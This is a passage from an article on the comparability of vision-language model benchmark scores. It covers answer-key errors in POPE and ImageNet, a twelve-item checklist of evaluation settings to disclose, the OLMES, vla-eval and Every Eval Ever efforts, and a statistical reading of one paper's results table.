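| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| LLaVA-NeXT, with Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7th) | 89.8 (16th) |
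| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 87.9 (13th) | 92.8 (5th) |

Most of the errors in the original answer key were false yeses, which favored models that readily answer yes. LLaVA-OneVision had lost points for answering no about objects that weren't in the image. With the corrected answers, its recall rose from 81.7% to 91.4%, while its precision barely changed.

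About 5.5% of POPE's original answers were wrong, not counting the ambiguous ones. LLaVA-1.5 led on POPE by 0.6 points in its developers' comparison, which is far too small a margin to be reliable with that many wrong answers.

Correcting a benchmark's answers doesn't always change how the models rank. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 photographs from ImageNet, a collection long used to test image classifiers. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but 38% of these photographs showed objects from several categories, and almost 10% had the wrong label. With the new labels, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4% and LLaVA-OneVision-72B's from 62.0% to 70.6%. All five vision-language models gained at least six points, and their ranking stayed the same.

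The gap between them and specialised classifiers changed much more. The best classifier, EVA-02, had trained on ImageNet's labels. Its score barely changed, from 90.1% to 90.0%, but its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. On photographs with a single correct label that differed from the original, EVA-02 scored 26.8% and GPT-4o 38.3%. Part of EVA-02's original lead probably came from repeating the labellers' mistakes, because it had learned some of their habits along with the categories.

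Some of the gains come from more lenient scoring. The new rule accepts any of several correct labels, and it counts every answer as right for the 4.3% of photographs that fit no category. The new labels also had errors. When annotators reviewed difficult photographs for which GPT-4o's answer differed from their label, they adopted its answer in about half the cases, either replacing their own label or adding to it.

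## What would a paper have to disclose for its scores to be comparable?

Two scores are comparable only if nothing but the models could explain the gap between them. A paper therefore has to state every part of the protocol that can move a score by as much as the gaps in its table, which are often only a point or two. That takes twelve items for each score:

| Item | What to state | Failure it prevents |
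|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and date, numerical precision, and the host or software that ran it | Two different models share a name, or a faulty host lowers a score |
| Benchmark edition and split | Version, language, split and number of questions scored | AI2D with masked labels stands next to AI2D without them |
| Exact prompt | The full text, including the template and any hints | Text from a recognition program passes for the model's own reading |
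| Image settings | Resolution, tiles, cropping and compression | Small labels become unreadable and the model gets the blame |
| Decoding and reasoning | Temperature, maximum reply length and reasoning effort | A length limit cuts off the reply before the answer |
| Tools | Every program the model could use, or "none" | A calculator's arithmetic counts as the model's |
| Extraction code | The code, and what it does with unreadable replies | A right answer scores zero because the word "Final" is missing |
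| Metric | The formula, its maximum and any averaging | MME perception points stand next to a full MME total |
| Judge version | The judge's dated name and its instructions | A change of judge looks like a change in the model |
| Number of runs | Replies per question, how they were combined, and the margin of error | A vote over 32 replies beats a single reply |
| Who ran it | The source of every score, including the rivals' | A rival loses because of unsuitable default settings |
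| Released outputs | Every reply and its grade | Nobody can find out which of the other failures occurred |

A team that uses one setup throughout can state most of these details once for a whole table. *PEAR* (2026), which presents a training method for vision-language models, does so for several of them. The team used VLMEvalKit, ran each test once, limited replies to 2,048 tokens, divided MME scores by 2,800 and scored POPE by F1.

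The team also discloses that it used GPT-4o to judge a few replies in its MMMU tests of 7-billion-parameter models, because the standard rules couldn't extract an answer from them. *ESC* (2026), a paper on a method for getting models to correct themselves, instead follows MMMU's official rules, which replace an unreadable multiple-choice answer with a random guess.

Scores listed as "MMMU, accuracy" can differ because of how unparseable replies are graded. Suppose 45 of MMMU's 900 replies can't be parsed, but 27 of them contain the right answer. Marking all 45 wrong adds nothing to the score. Guessing randomly among four options would get about 11 right and add 1.2 points, while a judge that recognised all 27 right answers would add 3 points.

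A paper would also have to state how many questions it scored, because evaluators sometimes drop some. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures. The interface used to access the model can affect the score even more. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

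Released outputs are the most valuable item to disclose because they make up for several others that may be missing. With the replies, a reader can apply another extraction rule or judge, correct wrong reference answers, and calculate a paired margin of error. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own runs of three language models with published records, reply by reply. On one reasoning test, a model called Pythia had a published score of zero, which would have looked like a lack of ability without the replies. The published replies were empty, while those from the new run contained text and included some correct answers.

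A model's outputs don't show the prompt or the image size, so a paper with room for only three items should give the outputs, the exact prompt and the image settings.

### OLMES and the "25-shot" score

Researchers would have less to disclose if they all made the same choices. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes one documented setup for each of ten multiple-choice text benchmarks. It argues that a model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, generally can't be interpreted if it is reported without the setup.

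Adding the number of worked examples in the prompt ("25-shot") doesn't solve this. Hugging Face and Meta both used 25 examples, but their scores differ:

| Model | Hugging Face, 25 examples | Meta, 25 examples | OLMES, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53.1 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The label "25-shot ARC-Challenge" describes two different methods. Hugging Face's program gave the model the question without the options, then measured how probable the model found the text of each option as a continuation. Meta listed the options in the prompt and scored the letter. Llama 3 leads the larger Llama 2 by 0.8 points under Hugging Face's method and by 11 points under Meta's.

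OLMES specifies the dataset split, the prompt wording, five hand-picked examples, and even the space before each option letter, which can change the token that the program looks up. It allows both scoring methods, because small models that have only learned to continue text often can't use option letters. Scoring the answer text instead requires a correction for length, since short answers tend to be more probable. Gu and colleagues chose one correction per benchmark. Across 15 models, this usually lowered scores by less than a point compared with choosing the best correction for each model, so at least this part of a common setup is fair to the models.

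The OLMES standard for language models would not work unchanged for vision-language models, because their encoders accept images of different sizes. A standard could fix the image file and the prompt, and require each developer to publish how its model resizes and cuts the image. LMMs-Eval and VLMEvalKit already implement much of this, but a paper reporting a score from either would still have to disclose the software version and any prompt written for that model.

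### How vla-eval sorted 657 robot results

A standard for new tests doesn't help with scores already in print. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *vla-eval* for vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and an instruction. They first wrote a canonical protocol for each of 17 benchmarks, specifying its tasks, metric and split, and which results can be compared. An AI agent then read 1,704 papers that cited the benchmarks and extracted results, and a person reviewed every entry. The resulting leaderboard has 657 results for more than 500 models.

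Many papers use the same benchmark name for different tests. CALVIN has four simulated environments, A to D. Some teams train a robot model in A, B and C and test it in D, which it has never seen, while others train it in all four. SimplerEnv has three robot setups, and papers on LIBERO report either four or five groups of tasks. Choi and colleagues declared scores from different CALVIN splits or SimplerEnv setups incomparable. They matched each published result to a test definition instead of converting one kind of score into another, and a person settled ambiguous cases. Their paper gives no explicit rule for excluding a result, so readers can't tell how many results they rejected as incomparable.

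This method can separate results only when the papers disclose the differences between them. Choi and colleagues did not re-run most of the 657, but they tested six models' code on up to three benchmarks and found that undisclosed settings can change scores substantially. One model's success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42% when they read the robot's position from the wrong source. Another model's paper didn't mention that its developer had cropped the camera image slightly, and leaving out the crop lowered the score by about three points. With the right settings, all six LIBERO scores came within about two points of the published ones. The published scores were mostly accurate, but the papers didn't contain enough information to reproduce them.

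### Shared formats, and who fills them in

*Every Eval Ever* is also the name of a shared file format that Batzner and colleagues launched in February 2026. Each file records who ran a test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what the metric means. A second file can hold the model's individual replies. The format accepts incomplete records and keeps conflicting ones. For example, its database holds two scores for the language model LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, from different evaluation harnesses.

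The database has grown quickly, to about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Hugging Face launched its own system in the same month. Its benchmark pages now collect scores automatically from model pages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Anyone can propose a score for a model, and Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes badges that mark scores as verified or community-provided.

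These numbers are evidence that people collect scores in a common format, but much weaker evidence that developers disclose more. Hugging Face requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. The converter between the two systems covers four benchmarks, none of which appears in the LLaVA papers. In the Every Eval Ever database, 98% of entries don't identify the service that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues say their format only partly supports image tests, so contributors may have to record tile counts and resolutions in a field for miscellaneous details.

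*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used this database to measure how often basic settings go unreported. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or maximum reply length. Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none.

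That zero probably overstates the problem. Some developers, including InternVL's, do publish their settings, and a program that copies a score from a results table can easily miss a temperature given in an appendix. But someone who looks up the score in the database can miss it just as easily.

Where several organisations had reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of the 181 groups of scores. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be noise. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

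Several groups have also written checklists. *EvalCards* (2025) bases its reporting template on a review of what earlier papers left out. The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, and includes the exact model version and any changes to the model that graded the answers. The US standards agency NIST published a draft guide for language models in January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes adoption of the guide as voluntary.

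The most detailed advice on record-keeping is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings, and keep the full logs of both the model and the judge. Developers of vision-language models show little sign of using any of these checklists. Reuel and colleagues observe that forms that evaluators must fill in by hand have not been widely adopted in the past.

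### Objections to a common record

A fixed prompt favours models trained on similar prompts, and developers will train for any prompt that becomes standard. Evaluators can test several prompts and publish all the scores. Another solution, from the International Network's guidance, is to keep the scoring identical for every model but let the prompts differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

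Evaluators then have to choose the prompts on separate questions from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark to choose prompts and 20–30% for the final score. On MMMU's validation set, that would leave 180 to 270 questions for the final score, and the margin of error for a score of 50% would grow from 3.3 points to between 6.0 and 7.3. If a benchmark has two public splits, it is better to choose prompts on one and report the score on the other.

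Disclosure can also spoil a test, because published questions and replies may end up in training data. Private test sets prevent this. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests models on data their developers never see. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the programme's first three tasks, which test vision-language models on images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results for one model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports NIST's warning that results on so few tasks shouldn't be assumed to predict general performance.

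NIST plans to publish the task, metric, score and uncertainty for each model. Without the questions and replies, outsiders have to trust NIST to check for extraction errors and wrong reference answers. For dangerous information, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent party and include a statement from that party in its own report. The same approach could help here.

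A company can update or withdraw a closed model at any time. A dated version name helps readers check whether two papers tested the same model. If the company has retired the model, anyone with the saved replies can still grade them again. A closed judge model can also be updated or withdrawn. If it is withdrawn, researchers can have a new judge grade the saved replies from every model and compare those scores.

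Full evaluations are also expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Much of this expense is avoidable, because a few benchmarks are far larger than they need to be. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), which looks for smaller sets of questions, starts with 386,324 questions, of which 214,354 (55%) come from VQAv2. A random sample of 1,000 VQAv2 questions would give a margin of error of about three points, which is enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one but not two models with similar scores.

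To be comparable, scores must come from the same subset of a benchmark's questions. For its larger benchmarks, OLMES draws 1,000 questions at random with a published seed, so that others can draw the same ones. But a seed only picks positions in a list, and the order of the list can change. When Batzner and colleagues repeated one test with the same published recipe, they got different questions because other software had reordered the rows. Papers should therefore publish the question numbers as well as the seed.

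### Reading a table from October 2026

*MMVistaReason* (2026) presents two vision-language models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and compares them with open and closed models. Five of its comparisons use averages over several benchmarks. The last column below gives an estimate of how many 1,000-question benchmarks each average would need for the lead to exceed what chance would usually produce. The estimate assumes that the error in the gap between two models' scores is as large as the error in one score, which Wang found to be typical on text benchmarks.

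| Comparison | Lead, points | Benchmarks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9B model over Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, overall | 0.3 | 87 |
| 4B model over Qwen3.5-9B, overall | 0.7 | 16 |
| 9B model over Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, real-world tasks | 1.1 | 5 |
| 9B model over 4B model, overall | 1.6 | 4 |
| 4B model over MFR-8B, overall | 1.9 | 3 |

The 0.3-point lead isn't sound evidence that the 9B model is better, whatever the settings were. Confirming a lead that small would take more benchmarks than even the Qwen3-VL report includes in its 66 rows. At most, we can conclude that the two models are about equal.

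The paper also presents this result as a sign of efficiency, because the Qwen model is much larger, with 35 billion parameters. But "A3B" in the Qwen model's name means that it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. If the 9B model uses all of its parameters, as its name suggests, it needs more computation per token than the Qwen model.

The comparison between the team's own two models is the soundest of the five because the team could easily run both under one protocol.

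The MMVistaReason models' leads over Qwen3.5-9B and MFR-8B depend on who ran those two models and with which prompts. The paper labels both Qwen3.5 models "Instruct", a name Alibaba has used for versions that answer without reasoning at length first. If "Instruct" means that here and the MMVistaReason models do reason at length, part of any lead over the Qwen models comes from the extra computation.

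The 9B model also beats GPT-5.1 on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams, with a score of 82.4. That comparison is sound only if GPT-5.1 had a suitable prompt and enough reasoning effort, and if the same extraction code and judge were used for both models.

A second table, which covers training stages and model sizes, offers better evidence. It has five MathVista scores for each size. The 4B scores range from 75.4 to 83.5, a difference of 8.1 points, or 81 of the 1,000 questions. This is more than twice the 3.5-point margin of error. If the team tested every stage in the same way, this is good evidence that training changed the model's ability on these questions. The best 4B score is 0.3 points, or three questions, below the best 9B score of 83.8, so MathVista provides no evidence that the larger model is better when each is at its best stage.
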